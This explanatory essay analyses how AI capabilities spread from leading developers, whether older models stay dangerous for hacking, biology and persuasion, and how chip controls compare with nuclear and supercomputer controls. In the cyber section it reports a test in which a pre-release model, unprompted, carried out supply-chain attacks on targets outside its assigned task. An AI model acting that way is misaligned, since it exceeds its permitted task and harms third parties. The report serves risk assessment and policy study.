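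Chess programs can be measured against humans or against each other. A cheap smartphone can beat the world champion, so anyone who only wants to beat humans needs no more computation than that. But a stronger program on a larger computer can beat the phone, so anyone who wants to beat other programs has a reason to keep spending.

### The evidence from 2025 and 2026

Gundlach and colleagues compared the best models with those that cost between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens, using scores on MMLU-Pro, a test with questions from many academic subjects. The cheaper models had come very close to the best. But test scores cannot exceed 100%, so we should expect this gap to close eventually even if the leaders keep improving in ways the test does not measure. When the researchers used the number of parameters as a rough stand-in for training cost, the gap between small models and the best looked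 constant or growing. They called the data inconclusive, which is reasonable because many recent small models learned from larger ones and so benefited from more computation than their size suggests.

The best evidence for a lasting lead comes from METR, a research group that measures the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person needs. Fogelson and colleagues used METR's data to estimate how a developer would have fared if it had never increased its spending after GPT-4. The leaders pull further ahead of it on task length, but the gap in the chance of finishing a task of a given length can widen and then close. They describe these as stylised estimates, not forecasts.

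METR's measurements also suggest that the table understates the value of a large budget. Between 2019 and 2025, the length of tasks the best models could complete doubled about every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. Effective computation grew about 14-fold a year by the figures in the meek-models argument, which would increase task length only 1.5-fold under the table's assumptions. If computation explained all of the measured growth, a hundredfold larger budget would increase task length about eightfold, compared with about twofold in the table. The true figure is probably lower than eight, since part of the growth came from new training methods and from letting models do more computation per task. The latter may not keep working, because Fogelson and colleagues cite an analysis in which Toby Ord found sharply diminishing returns to it on METR's tasks.

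The four-month lag of open-weight models doesn't settle the question either. If the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every seven months, a four-month lag means the best closed models can handle tasks about 1.5 times as long as the best open ones can. If the lag stayed the same, so would that ratio, but the difference in hours would keep growing. More importantly, the companies that release the best open models spend heavily and keep spending more, so their success does not show what a developer with a small, constant budget can do.

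Leaders might also stop outspending everyone else. They can keep raising their spending only if revenue grows fast enough to pay for it, which Fogelson and colleagues say it has so far. If customers were mostly satisfied with cheaper models, revenue would grow more slowly and the gap in computation between leaders and followers would start to shrink. A limit on how much performance customers want could therefore help followers by making extra performance less valuable and by giving leaders less reason to pay for it. But leaders can slow the improvement of small developers' models by keeping their best methods secret. Fogelson and colleagues say this secrecy delays small developers from catching up but doesn't prevent it, as long as some progress is still shared.

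### Who leads in AI, and who owns the chips

Epoch AI tracks the computing used by five leading developers: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. It estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) together owned about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Only Google and Meta are in both groups.

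Nobody publishes a full record of who owns AI chips, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates total sales from the chip makers' accounts and divides them among buyers using company statements, analysts' estimates and press reports. It counts each chip as a number of Nvidia H100s, based on its peak speed at low precision, which does not fully capture how useful the chip is. Some data centres have several owners, and the estimates leave out chips smuggled into China. A post in Epoch AI's newsletter gives the five companies' share as "about two-thirds", up from about 60%, so the figure of 71% may be a few points too high. In both estimates, the share has risen by 7 or 8 points in under two years.

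OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their computing. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* reports that OpenAI used 0.2 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2023 and an estimated 1.9 gigawatts two years later, mostly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave. A company can therefore lead in AI without owning the hardware, much as a small drug company can invent a medicine without the money to sell it worldwide. But its suppliers may also be its competitors. Anthropic gets most of its computing from Amazon and Google, and Google's own AI laboratory competes with it. Renting from several suppliers gives a developer some protection if one raises its prices or refuses to renew a contract.

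Chinese companies together own just over 5% of AI computing power, less than any one of the largest American cloud companies, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* finds that their share has fallen. DeepSeek still matched GPT-4 less than two years after GPT-4's release. A small share of the world's chips can be enough to train a strong model, because one training run needs only a small part of the total.

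Laboratories trying to build the best model have less than half of the world's AI computing. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, out of about 16 million in operation. Google DeepMind probably used slightly under half of Google's computing. Google and Meta use much of the rest of their capacity to choose advertisements and recommend content, and Google also uses it to serve cloud customers. Either company could give its AI laboratory far more computing without buying more chips, but it would lose some of the income that pays for its chips.

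## Whether old capability stays dangerous: obsolete computers and fission bombs

Most people who use AI will never have the best model, so we need to know what someone with bad intentions could do with an older, cheaper one. An older model is less dangerous where doing harm requires beating a newer one, as in chess, but some harms don't require that, just as an old bomb can still destroy a city when newer bombs exist.

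Harm can depend on the *gap* between attacker and defender, which is a matter of relative capability, or on the *level* the attacker has reached, which is a matter of absolute capability. If *a* is the attacker's capability, *d* is the defender's, and *f* rises with whatever is inside the brackets, then

*gap-dependent harm = f(a − d)*

*level-dependent harm = f(a)*

Suppose an attacker's capability stays at 10 while the defender's improves from 6 to 14. The attacker starts 4 ahead and ends 4 behind, so gap-dependent harm shrinks or disappears. Level-dependent harm stays the same because it does not depend on the defender.

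ASCI Red was the fastest computer in the world in June 1997, at 1.068 teraflop/s. A single chip from LineShine is now about 45 times as fast, so owning an ASCI Red no longer gives anyone an advantage over a rival. The bomb that the United States dropped on Hiroshima in 1945 killed an estimated 70,000 to 140,000 people by the end of that year. The same bomb would still destroy the centre of a city, because eight decades of better weapons have not made people or buildings much harder to destroy.

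A generic drug is a harmless example of an old capability that keeps its value. Fluoxetine relieves depression as well as it did in 1988, and it helps a patient just as much when others take something newer. Antibiotics are an exception because bacteria evolve resistance to them, much as improving defenses can make an old attack less effective.

Neither the bomb nor the supercomputer fits its type perfectly. The damage a bomb does depends on its level of capability, but whether it reaches its target depends on the gap between attacker and defender, and a propeller-driven bomber of 1945 would have little chance against modern air defences. An old computer can still do everything it once did. The F-22's designers used a Cray that a cheap laptop would now beat, and the same calculations would still help someone design a similar aircraft. Old computing power has lost its military importance mostly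 because everyone has it and because building an aircraft takes far more than calculation.

### The cipher that stayed in use

Old computing power can also remain dangerous when its target doesn't change. The Data Encryption Standard (DES) was a cipher, a method of scrambling messages so that only someone with the right key can read them. IBM designed it, the US National Security Agency modified it, and the US government adopted it as a federal standard in 1977. Its 56-bit keys allow about 72 quadrillion possibilities, and an attacker with enough computing power can try them all.

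In the 1990s US officials claimed that breaking one DES-encrypted message would take multimillion-dollar networks of computers several months. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a non-profit that campaigns for civil liberties online, built a machine to prove them wrong. The machine, an ordinary personal computer connected to a large array of custom chips, took less than a year to build and cost less than $250,000. In a public contest it tried more than 88 billion keys a second and found the right one after 56 hours. The previous record, set by a network of tens of thousands of computers, was 39 days.

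At that speed, trying every key takes about nine and a half days, so an average search takes nearly five. This one was shorter because it happened to find the key after trying about a quarter of them. In January 1999 the machine and a worldwide network of other computers together found another key in nearly 23 hours, according to EFF (1999).

Defenders could easily respond with longer keys. The replacement cipher, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), has keys of at least 128 bits, 72 more than DES, and each additional bit doubles the number of possible keys. If the cost of computing falls by a factor of 1.5 a year, as it has for supercomputers, one extra bit offsets about 1.7 years of progress and 72 bits offset more than 120 years, assuming nobody finds a shortcut that avoids trying the keys one by one. NIST (2005), the US standards agency, describes AES as both faster and stronger than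 DES.

But many defenders were slow to change. Between a third and a half of encryption products used DES when EFF built its machine. The US government approved AES in 2001 but did not withdraw DES as a federal standard until 2005, seven years after the demonstration. In 2013 about half of the world's six billion mobile phones still used DES, according to The Register (2013). The security researcher Karsten Nohl tested 1,000 SIM cards, the chips that identify a phone to its network, and could take control of a quarter of them. Applying that share to the three billion phones that used DES gives 750 million vulnerable phones, and Scientific American's *SIM Card Flaw Could Allow Hijacking of Millions of Phones* reports the same figure. This estimate is rough, since the 1,000 cards may not have been typical.

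Microsoft was still telling administrators to find and disable DES in their networks before a Windows security update in September 2025, 27 years after the weakness became public. Windows computers did not use DES by default to identify themselves to each other, but other companies' software might still rely on it.

Upgrading to a stronger cipher also didn't protect messages already sent. Someone who recorded a DES message in 1990 could keep it until a cracking machine was affordable and then read it, even if the sender had since changed ciphers, because the message's protection was fixed on the day it was sent. For organisations that kept up, the harm from breaking DES depended on the gap between attackers' and defenders' capability. For old messages and old equipment, it depended on the attackers' absolute level of capability, so cheap computing remained a threat to them.

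### Easy nukes

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a world in which nuclear weapons had turned out to be easy to make. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, but building a bomb required fissile material that is hard to produce. In Bostrom's "easy nukes" scenario, anyone can make a bomb at home from common materials.

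Szilard would want to keep this secret, but to persuade other physicists to stop publishing he would have to tell them why, which would spread the idea. If a government banned research in nuclear physics, people would wonder why, and some would work it out. Scientists abroad would discover it independently. Banning the materials would be nearly impossible because they are everywhere. Bostrom expects that many cities would be destroyed, and in his optimistic scenario the survivors live under strict surveillance.

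His argument relies on large numbers. Almost nobody wants to destroy a city, but a few people do, and he calls the few who would accept even the ruin of civilisation the "apocalyptic residual". If *n* people are able to do it and a fraction *q* of people would want to,

*expected number of attackers = n × q*

Suppose one adult in ten million would destroy a city if it were easy. If only 10,000 people have the means, the expected number of attackers is 0.001. If all of the world's roughly six billion adults have the means, it is 600. The number rises because the capability has become cheaper, even though people's motives are the same, and with level-dependent harm no defence offsets the fall in cost.

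Bostrom also weighs how easy a weapon is to make against how destructive it is. If five moderately skilled people needed a year to make one small nuclear device, terrorists would be more dangerous, but most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could make a biological weapon that killed billions from a single release, he thinks civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years. The more harm a single use can do, the harder a weapon can be to make and still cause a disaster.

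Bostrom regards it as an open question whether any such technology exists, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that none does. The economist Robin Hanson is sceptical. In "Vulnerable World Hypothesis", on the blog *Overcoming Bias*, he writes that people keep warning that small groups are becoming able to do more damage with guns, germs or computer hacking, but he has yet to see a data series showing such a trend. He also warns against basing policy on unlikely extreme cases. His first point is a fair reply to anyone who claims the trend is already visible. It is weaker against Bostrom's argument, because a single unlucky discovery would not show up in the data until after people had used it. But Bostrom's thought experiment doesn't show how likely such a discovery is.

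### Attack and defence at different scales

There are defences against most kinds of attack, so we also need to know who benefits when both sides get more capability. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) studies this with simple models, including one of *zero days*, software flaws that an attacker knows about but the software's makers and users do not.

Suppose that a program has *N* flaws, and that attacker and defender each find flaws at random, one for each unit of effort. If the attacker's effort is *A* and the defender's is *D*, neither more than *N*, the expected number of zero days is

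*zero days = A × (N − D) / N*

The attacker finds *A* flaws, and the defender has missed a fraction *(N − D)/N* of them. The table shows the result for a program with 100 flaws when both sides make the same effort.

| Effort by each side | Zero days for the attacker |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 20 | 16 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 80 | 16 |
| 100 | 0 |

When both sides put little effort into finding flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so more effort on both sides helps the attacker. Once the defender has found nearly all the flaws, further effort helps the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this *offensive-then-defensive scaling*. They found the same pattern in a model of ground invasions, where an attacker can break through gaps in a thin defensive line until the defender has enough troops to fill them.

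The model also shows why an attacker with old tools usually falls behind. If the attacker stays at 20 while the defender goes from 20 to 90, the number of zero days falls from 16 to 2. The defender can reach that point sooner if both sides find the same flaws. They could easily do so if both use the same AI model, since automated tools may overlap more in what they find than people with their own methods. A defender who runs the AI model first can fix most of what the attacker would find later.

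The model's two main weaknesses are its assumptions that no new flaws appear and that the defender's fix for each flaw reaches every user at once. Programmers add flaws all the time, and Garfinkel and Dafoe say that defenders win in the long run only if they find flaws faster than new ones arrive. The DES case shows how long a fix can take to reach everyone. Even without a zero day, an attacker can use publicly known flaws against anyone who has not installed the fix.

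More capability does not always end up helping the defender. In a model of missile defence, *A* missiles attack a ship that fires *D* interceptors. Each interceptor has a chance *P* of stopping its missile, and each missile that gets through hits with probability *Q*. The expected number of hits is

*hits = Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)*

Suppose a defender fires two interceptors at each missile, each interceptor has an 80% chance of stopping it, and every missile that gets through hits. Ten missiles then score 0.4 hits on average. If both sides have ten times as many, the average rises to 4 hits, even though the defender spends as much per missile as before. A ship may survive that, but if each missile carried a nuclear warhead and were aimed at a city, even an average of 0.4 hits would be a disaster. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a defender could fire enough interceptors to close off every path,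 because the interceptors would get in each other's way.

### How long defenders need

Toner's adaptation buffer runs from a capability's first appearance at the leading edge until many people have it. Let *L* be the diffusion lag and *T* the time that defenders need, both counted from that first appearance. Then

*exposure = max(0, T − L)*

is how long attackers have the capability before the defence is ready. The lag between the best closed AI models and the best open-weight ones is about four months. If the defence takes 3 months, exposure is zero, with a month to spare. If it takes 24 months, exposure is 20 months.

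Bostrom describes the same idea as a vulnerability that opens when a dangerous capability becomes available and closes when an affordable defence does. If no defence is possible, *T* is infinite and the exposure never ends. He suspects that this may be true of nuclear explosions. Level-dependent harm is therefore the extreme case of a slow defence.

Averages hide most of the exposure because some defenders are much slower than others. Suppose 80% of organisations need three months to protect themselves, 15% need a year and 5% need three years, and the lag is four months.

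| Share of organisations | Time needed | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3 months | 0 |
| 15% | 12 months | 8 months |
| 5% | 36 months | 32 months |

The average exposure is 2.8 months, and more than half of it comes from the slowest 5% of organisations. Most organisations are ready in time, but attackers could still spend more than two years attacking the rest.

Defenders can also start late. Pilz and colleagues note that developers may not find all of a model's dangerous abilities before release, and that some may become apparent only once malicious users have the model too. If defenders take two months to notice a capability, the three-month defence is ready at month five and leaves a month of exposure. With DES, defenders mostly wasted a very long buffer, even though scientists had argued for about twenty years that it was breakable. The cheap machine came 21 years after DES was adopted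 in 1977, and the federal standard ended after 28, so the exposure lasted seven years. The last Windows networks to drop DES were exposed for about 27 years.

Toner mentions two ways to lengthen the buffer. One is to delay when a capability becomes widely available, for example by keeping the newest models private for a while. Twelve more months of lag would cut the 20 months of exposure to 8. The other is to forecast a capability so that defenders can start preparing before it exists. Starting six months early would cut the 20 months to 14.

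She does not claim that this will always be enough. The buffer may be too short or the defence too hard, and several new threats may arrive at once. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a capability that has spread to a given extent, and argues that it becomes more important as more developers can build advanced models. Unlike the exposure formula, this definition includes measures that limit damage after an attack, such as recovery plans.

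### Cyber attacks

Of the dangerous AI capabilities people discuss most, hacking is the clearest case of gap-dependent harm. Once a defender installs a *patch*, a change to a program that removes a flaw, attacks that relied on the flaw stop working. Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, suggest that defenders could use tools based on leading models to find vulnerabilities before attackers can exploit them with weaker models.

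The UK AI Security Institute's results from 2026 show that the attacking side is improving quickly. In May, recent models scored above the earlier trend in its cyber tests. In September, as The Next Web reported, the institute tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the filters that block cyber attacks switched off. In 29.2% of simulated runs, the model completed a *supply-chain attack*, which corrupts software that other people install. Nobody had asked it to, and the targets were outside its assigned task. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did this in 6.3% of runs.

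These figures depend on both whether a model can carry out the attack and whether it chooses to without being asked, so a criminal who requested the attack might succeed more than 29.2% of the time. The simulation does not show how well the attack would work against real companies with security staff. The institute puts the open-weight lag on cyber tasks at 4 to 7 months, so if the lag holds, people could download a model of similar ability in the first half of 2027. The filters would not protect anyone then, because users can remove them from a model that runs on their own computers.

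Whether four to seven months is long enough depends on the defender. A large cloud company can patch its own servers within days. A hospital or a water company may run equipment that its maker no longer patches, and may have to replace it to be safe. If the hospital needs three years to do so, it is exposed for 29 to 32 months. For old systems that nobody can patch, the harm from hacking is level-dependent, as it was with old SIM cards.

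### Biology

Biological weapons look more like easy nukes. A pathogen does not become less deadly because a stronger one exists, and human immune systems do not get updates as software does. Pilz and colleagues suggest that even a very capable model for predicting protein structures might not easily find a cure for a toxic substance that somebody designed with a weaker model. Some of the relevant tools also need little computation. Training AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, took about a thousandth of the computation used to train GPT-3, so a high price at the leading edge of AI would not keep people from building similar tools.

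Defence is still possible against biological harm, unlike against a nuclear explosion. Toner lists protective equipment, disease monitoring, broad-spectrum medicines and vaccines, and checks on customers who order sensitive materials. Most of these take years to build, while open-weight models trail the leading ones by a few months. Harm from biology may therefore be gap-dependent in principle but behave as if level-dependent for a long time.

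That matters only if AI helps people make such weapons. In 2025 Toner thought the danger from models that help beginners make known pathogens was already clear enough to start preparing for. The most direct test since then is a randomised trial published in February 2026, which used models from mid-2025. It gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a set of laboratory tasks. Everyone could search the internet, but only one group could also use AI models.

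Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, which was the main measure, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A difference that small could easily be due to chance. A later analysis that pooled the separate tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The uncertainty range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have made success anywhere from a quarter less likely to more than twice as likely.

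Only nine people finished, so the trial could detect only a very large effect. It is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers within a few weeks, but weak evidence that they gave no help at all. The results also can't be extended to trained biologists, who might gain more from advice because they can already do the practical work, or to the much stronger models of 2026. If practical skill was the obstacle, it may remain one for a while, as tacit knowledge has in nuclear weapons work.

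### Persuasion

AI can also persuade people, for good or bad purposes. Hackenburg and colleagues reported in a June 2026 preprint that AI systems changed people's minds more than champion debaters did, and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Other researchers have had little time to check the work, but a donation is better evidence of persuasion than an answer on a questionnaire because it costs money.

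The preprint compares AI with human persuaders, so it measures how persuasive AI has become but gives little evidence about how a defence would change the effect. An old model's persuasive skill will not fade just because a better model exists, so on this view persuasion is level-dependent. But audiences may learn to distrust messages from machines, as many people learned to ignore junk mail, and old techniques would then lose their effect. The preprint cannot settle this, because people's response to one exposure does not show how they would respond after many.

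How dangerous an old model remains probably also depends on whether anyone argues the other side. In an election, two campaigns with equally good AI models may cancel out much of each other's influence, while a campaign with a weaker model could lose votes. A fraudster who writes to a lonely pensioner has no rival in the conversation and needs only a model good enough to convince the victim. A bank can still protect the pensioner by delaying suspicious payments, which works equally well against old and new models.

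### Why AI as a whole is neither type

A general-purpose AI model can write software, explain biology and hold a conversation, and each of its abilities has its own *T*. An old model may be nearly useless for hacking a bank, useful for hacking a hospital and still persuasive, so nobody can name one date after which it is safe for everyone to have. People who compare AI with nuclear weapons, or with ordinary software that goes out of date, are treating it as one capability.

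AI also differs from a bomb in how much else the attacker needs. A bomb does the damage itself once it reaches its target, while a model mostly produces text and code. To cause physical harm, an attacker with a model also needs materials, skill and time, which may be much harder to get than the model. This argument is strongest for biological attacks and weakest for hacking, where the model can carry out the whole attack through a computer.

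A software company can defend itself with the same model an attacker uses, by running it on its own code and repairing the flaws it finds. Owning a similar bomb may deter a nuclear attack, but it cannot protect a city from the explosion. Toner thinks that having better models than attackers can protect defenders to some extent in some cases, but that it is only one part of a defence. A commenter on her article added that "automation isn't automatic", meaning that a better model does not help a defender who has not prepared to use it.

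Unlike a 1945 fission bomb or a 1997 supercomputer, an old AI model can also get better after its release. Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can train it further, connect it to new tools or let it do more computation on each question. Toner warns that new techniques might suddenly make already widespread models much better at hacking. The lag for that capability would then be close to zero, because the people who want it would already have the model and need only the technique.

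Finally, in both types a person uses the capability to do harm. Toner limits her argument to such misuse. She is much less hopeful about adapting to AI systems that act against everyone's wishes, because people have no experience with machines smarter than themselves. Whether an old system of that sort stayed dangerous would depend on whether newer systems could contain it, and therefore on whether people controlled the newer ones.

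## What the cases imply for controlling AI

Governments have tried to control all three older technologies by guarding the material needed for nuclear bombs, restricting exports of fast computers, and setting the dates on which companies may copy a medicine. Each case suggests an argument about AI, and people who disagree about AI policy often have different cases in mind.

### Guarding chips like uranium

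The argument from the bomb is:

1. Nobody can build a nuclear weapon without fissile material, and governments held back the bomb by guarding that material.
2. AI depends on advanced chips as the bomb depends on fissile material.
3. So governments can hold back the spread of AI by guarding advanced chips.

The best-known proposal of this kind is in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. They want governments to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". The seller of a high-end chip would need a licence naming the buyer, and the buyer would have to report any resale or move. Officials would visit data centres, and tamper-evident cameras would confirm between visits that the chips were still there.

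Chips could also prove roughly where they are. A computer at a known place sends the chip a signal and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so

*greatest possible distance = speed of light × reply time / 2*

A chip that replies to a computer within 2 milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of it. If a dealer sold a chip to a buyer in Singapore and smugglers took it to China, it could not reply to a computer in Singapore that quickly, and the smugglers could not speed up the reply.

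Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep strong AI from terrorists and other "rogue actors", while the great powers deter each other by threatening to sabotage any project that might give one of them a monopoly. They do not expect to keep strong AI from China, but they hope China would guard its own chips, for the same reason that the United States wanted Russia to guard its uranium after the Soviet Union collapsed. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes permanent institutions, including an AI agency modelled on the IAEA.

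The first premise is only partly true. Fissile material did slow the spread of the bomb, but Kemp found that nearly all states can now build a basic centrifuge. Most governments that could have built a bomb did not want one, which made the material easier to guard. Nearly every government and large company wants advanced AI, so the same controls would face much more pressure. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, an essay in AI Frontiers, points out that export controls also give buyers a reason to develop substitutes.

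The second premise depends on how chips compare with fissile material.

| | Fissile material | Advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Scarcity | Nobody openly sells it for weapons | Companies sell them in very large numbers |
| Detectability | Radioactive; leaves traces that inspectors can find | No such trace, but a large data centre uses a lot of power and gives off heat |
| Suppliers | Many states could make it | One company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes most of the best chips |
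| Substitutes | None for a fission bomb | Older chips in larger numbers, rented computing, better methods |
| Needed again for each use? | Yes; every bomb uses up its own | Training happens once; running each copy takes far fewer chips |

Chips look easier to guard than uranium because they depend on fewer suppliers. TSMC relies on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML, and Nvidia dominates chip design. But AI Frontiers expects this concentration to be temporary because Chinese companies have strong reasons to catch up. The domestic processors in LineShine suggest that these companies can replace at least some foreign chips.

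AI is closer to nuclear material in how easily it can be detected than critics sometimes suggest. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI* (2023) argues that routine inspections can find even tiny traces of nuclear material. That is true where inspectors have access, but the IAEA cannot currently say where Iran's enriched uranium is. The largest AI data centres are hard to hide because they can use hundreds of megawatts of power.

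Smaller training runs are much easier to hide. According to Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, training the language model BLOOM took about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts, which is about a 280th of what LineShine uses. Power use alone also cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation. Ansari cites software that recognises AI training with 95% accuracy from signals such as power use and network traffic, but only when nobody is trying to fool it. Suppose that one in a hundred large computing jobs is AI training, and that the software is right 95% of the time about both kinds of job. Out of 10,000 jobs, it would flag 95 of the 100 training runs and 495 of the other 9,900 jobs, so about five out of six alarms would be false.

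### A released model cannot be recalled

The most important difference, shown in the last row of the table, is that guarding fissile material limits the number of bombs as well as the number of builders, because each bomb needs its own material. Guarding chips limits who can train a strong model, but one training run can supply any number of copies. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) similarly contrasts fission, which needs rare materials, with models that spread cheaply once somebody releases their weights (the trained parameters). Nobody can recall or repair a released copy, and Ansari notes that users can remove or forge the data showing where it came from.

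The most careless developer therefore matters more than the average one. Suppose ten developers have models with the same dangerous ability, and each has an independent 10% chance in a given year of releasing its weights or having them stolen. The probability that at least one model's weights get out that year is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. Enough stolen uranium for one bomb yields only one bomb, but anyone with a suitable computer can use a model once a thief publishes its weights.

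Chips still matter after a model is released because they limit how many copies a person can run at once. A criminal with one server can run far fewer simultaneous scams than one with a thousand. Restricting access to chips can therefore reduce harms that require many copies, but it does little against harms that need only one good answer.

Hendrycks and colleagues recognise this problem, so they also propose guarding the weights. They think no company can realistically protect its weights from a superpower's spies, and that trying would damage American AI because so many of its researchers are Chinese nationals. They would settle for security good enough to stop terrorists and disgruntled employees. They also propose an international ban on releasing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist.

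Such a ban would control information, so its closest precedent is encryption rather than uranium. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some, as the Knight First Amendment Institute describes. Protesters printed the source code of an encryption algorithm on T-shirts. Court rulings and executive action eventually rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. A strong model's weights are much longer than that source code, but they still fit on a hard drive. But few people thought encryption software could help someone kill thousands of people, so governments might defend a ban on dangerous weights more firmly.

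### What the nuclear comparison is good for

Some scholars defend the comparison without claiming that AI and nuclear weapons are alike. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She found that many use the history for its theories of deterrence, as a warning, or as a reminder that governments once took radical proposals seriously. These uses don't depend on chips resembling uranium.

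One warning is the Baruch Plan, which the United States presented to the United Nations in 1946 and which would have put nuclear raw materials and all dangerous nuclear work under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it, and one study in Hatz's review concludes that Soviet leaders saw it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. A chip treaty written by the countries that now control the chip supply could look much the same to China. According to the same study, the NPT later succeeded because by then both superpowers were vulnerable and both gained from stopping other countries from getting nuclear weapons.

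Hatz's reply is a good defence of studying nuclear history, but it doesn't show whether guarding chips would work. She also reports that writers on the subject often doubt that an "IAEA for AI" could monitor software that changes quickly and spreads widely.

Critics and defenders also disagree about civilian use. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) accepts that bombs and large AI models both need finite physical inputs, but says that AI has no equivalent of the sharp line between civil and military nuclear programmes. The Käte Hamburger Kolleg Aachen's *Can Nuclear History Serve as a Laboratory* answers that most nuclear crises have been disputes about where that line is. Iran's former limit of 3.67% enrichment, for example, was negotiated. This corrects the history fairly, but the negotiators could agree on a percentage that inspectors can measure, and AI has no equally good measure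 of danger. The usual substitute is the amount of computation used in training, which is a poor guide to what a model can do after later improvements.

### Whether chips will go the way of computers

The argument from supercomputers is more pessimistic:

1. Governments restricted fast computers, but buyers matched them with clusters of ordinary parts.
2. AI developers can also get round restrictions, by using better methods, older chips or rented computing.
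3. So controls on chips can delay the spread of a capability but cannot stop it.

The first premise is true for the speeds that mattered in the 1990s, although a cluster was often less useful than its rating suggested. Whether the second is true depends on how many chips a developer needs.

AI chips are far too numerous to track by the standard that computer sellers used in 1995, and AI Frontiers cites reports of large-scale smuggling to China. But smugglers would have to move many chips to matter at the leading edge. DeepSeek used 2.788 million chip-hours for V3, equivalent to about 1,900 chips running for two months. A run as large as Grok 4's, at 5 × 10^26 operations, would take about 160,000 H100s three months at 40% of their peak speed. Smugglers could plausibly supply 1,900 chips, but would find 160,000 much harder to hide.

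Chip controls can therefore work better against someone trying to lead than against someone trying to match an old model. This was also part of the original reasoning for the controls. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates*, McGuire, who worked in the Biden administration, recalls that officials expected computing power to become much more important to AI, so a shortage of chips would be a greater disadvantage each year.

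In *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute, Paul Scharre estimated how long such controls could delay a follower. He projected that the cost of training a model of fixed capability would fall about fourfold a year, or 1,000-fold in five years. The examples of retraining suggest a fall closer to threefold a year, or about 240-fold in five years. At either rate, most organisations that are now far too poor to train today's models would be able to afford to within a decade.

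Scharre also estimated that by 2027 a developer restricted to older chips could pay about ten times as much for the same training run. He assumed that better methods halve the computation needed every eight or nine months, which is about a 2.7-fold improvement each year. If the restricted developer can use those methods, the delay is

*delay = ln(10) / ln(2.7) ≈ 2.3 years*

This agrees with Scharre's conclusion that restricted developers would be only two to three years behind. In practice the lag has been shorter, partly because a follower can download a released model without training anything. His tenfold penalty also assumed that the controls would be as effective as possible, which they have not been.

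An essay from the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, goes further and predicts that a graduate student will eventually be able to train human-level AI on an ordinary university cluster. If a leading training run cost between $550 million and $1.7 billion in early 2026, and the cost of matching it falls threefold a year, matching it would cost $100,000 after about eight or nine years. This assumes that the decline does not slow down and that 2026 models count as human-level. Even if the date is wrong by several years, a government that relied only on chip controls would eventually have to monitor university clusters.

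### Clusters and thresholds again

Developers have begun to train models on computers that are far apart, repeating the history of clusters. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across several continents. While training one of them, INTELLECT-1, the sites exchanged data only once every 38 minutes. If each exchange took two minutes, the computers would spend only about 5% of their time waiting, so even a slow connection would be enough. The largest of these models had about a fortieth as many parameters as Llama 3.1 405B, and nobody knows whether the method can keep up with the leading edge.

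A developer can also split a training run to stay below a reporting threshold. BLOOM's training run, which took about 5.8 × 10^23 operations, could appear in the records as 58 separate jobs of 10^22 each. Cloud companies would notice only if they shared information about their customers.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a "systemic risk", which its developer must assess and reduce. Grok 4 used about 50 times that many operations. As followers find more efficient methods, they can use far fewer operations to match an ability that once required 10^25. A developer could also train a large model, never release it, and distill it into a smaller one below the threshold. The European Commission can change the threshold, but the Act has no formula for adjusting it automatically.

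An outdated threshold matters less for a reporting rule than for an export limit. If the largest developers must report their work, the threshold can rise with the leading edge and still cover the models with the newest abilities. An export limit has to stay below the level at which a buyer could do harm, and that level falls as methods improve. The EU's threshold could therefore remain useful for longer than the American limits on computer exports did.

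Chips that count their own operations would make it harder to hide a training run. Ansari cites an estimate that leading companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such meters, and another four years to deploy them widely enough. If the cost of training a model of fixed capability falls to a third each year, it would by then be between a 400th and a 6,500th of what it is now. The meters could still help a treaty that limits the most powerful models of that time, but they would come too late to control the abilities that worry people today.

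### Delay and resilience

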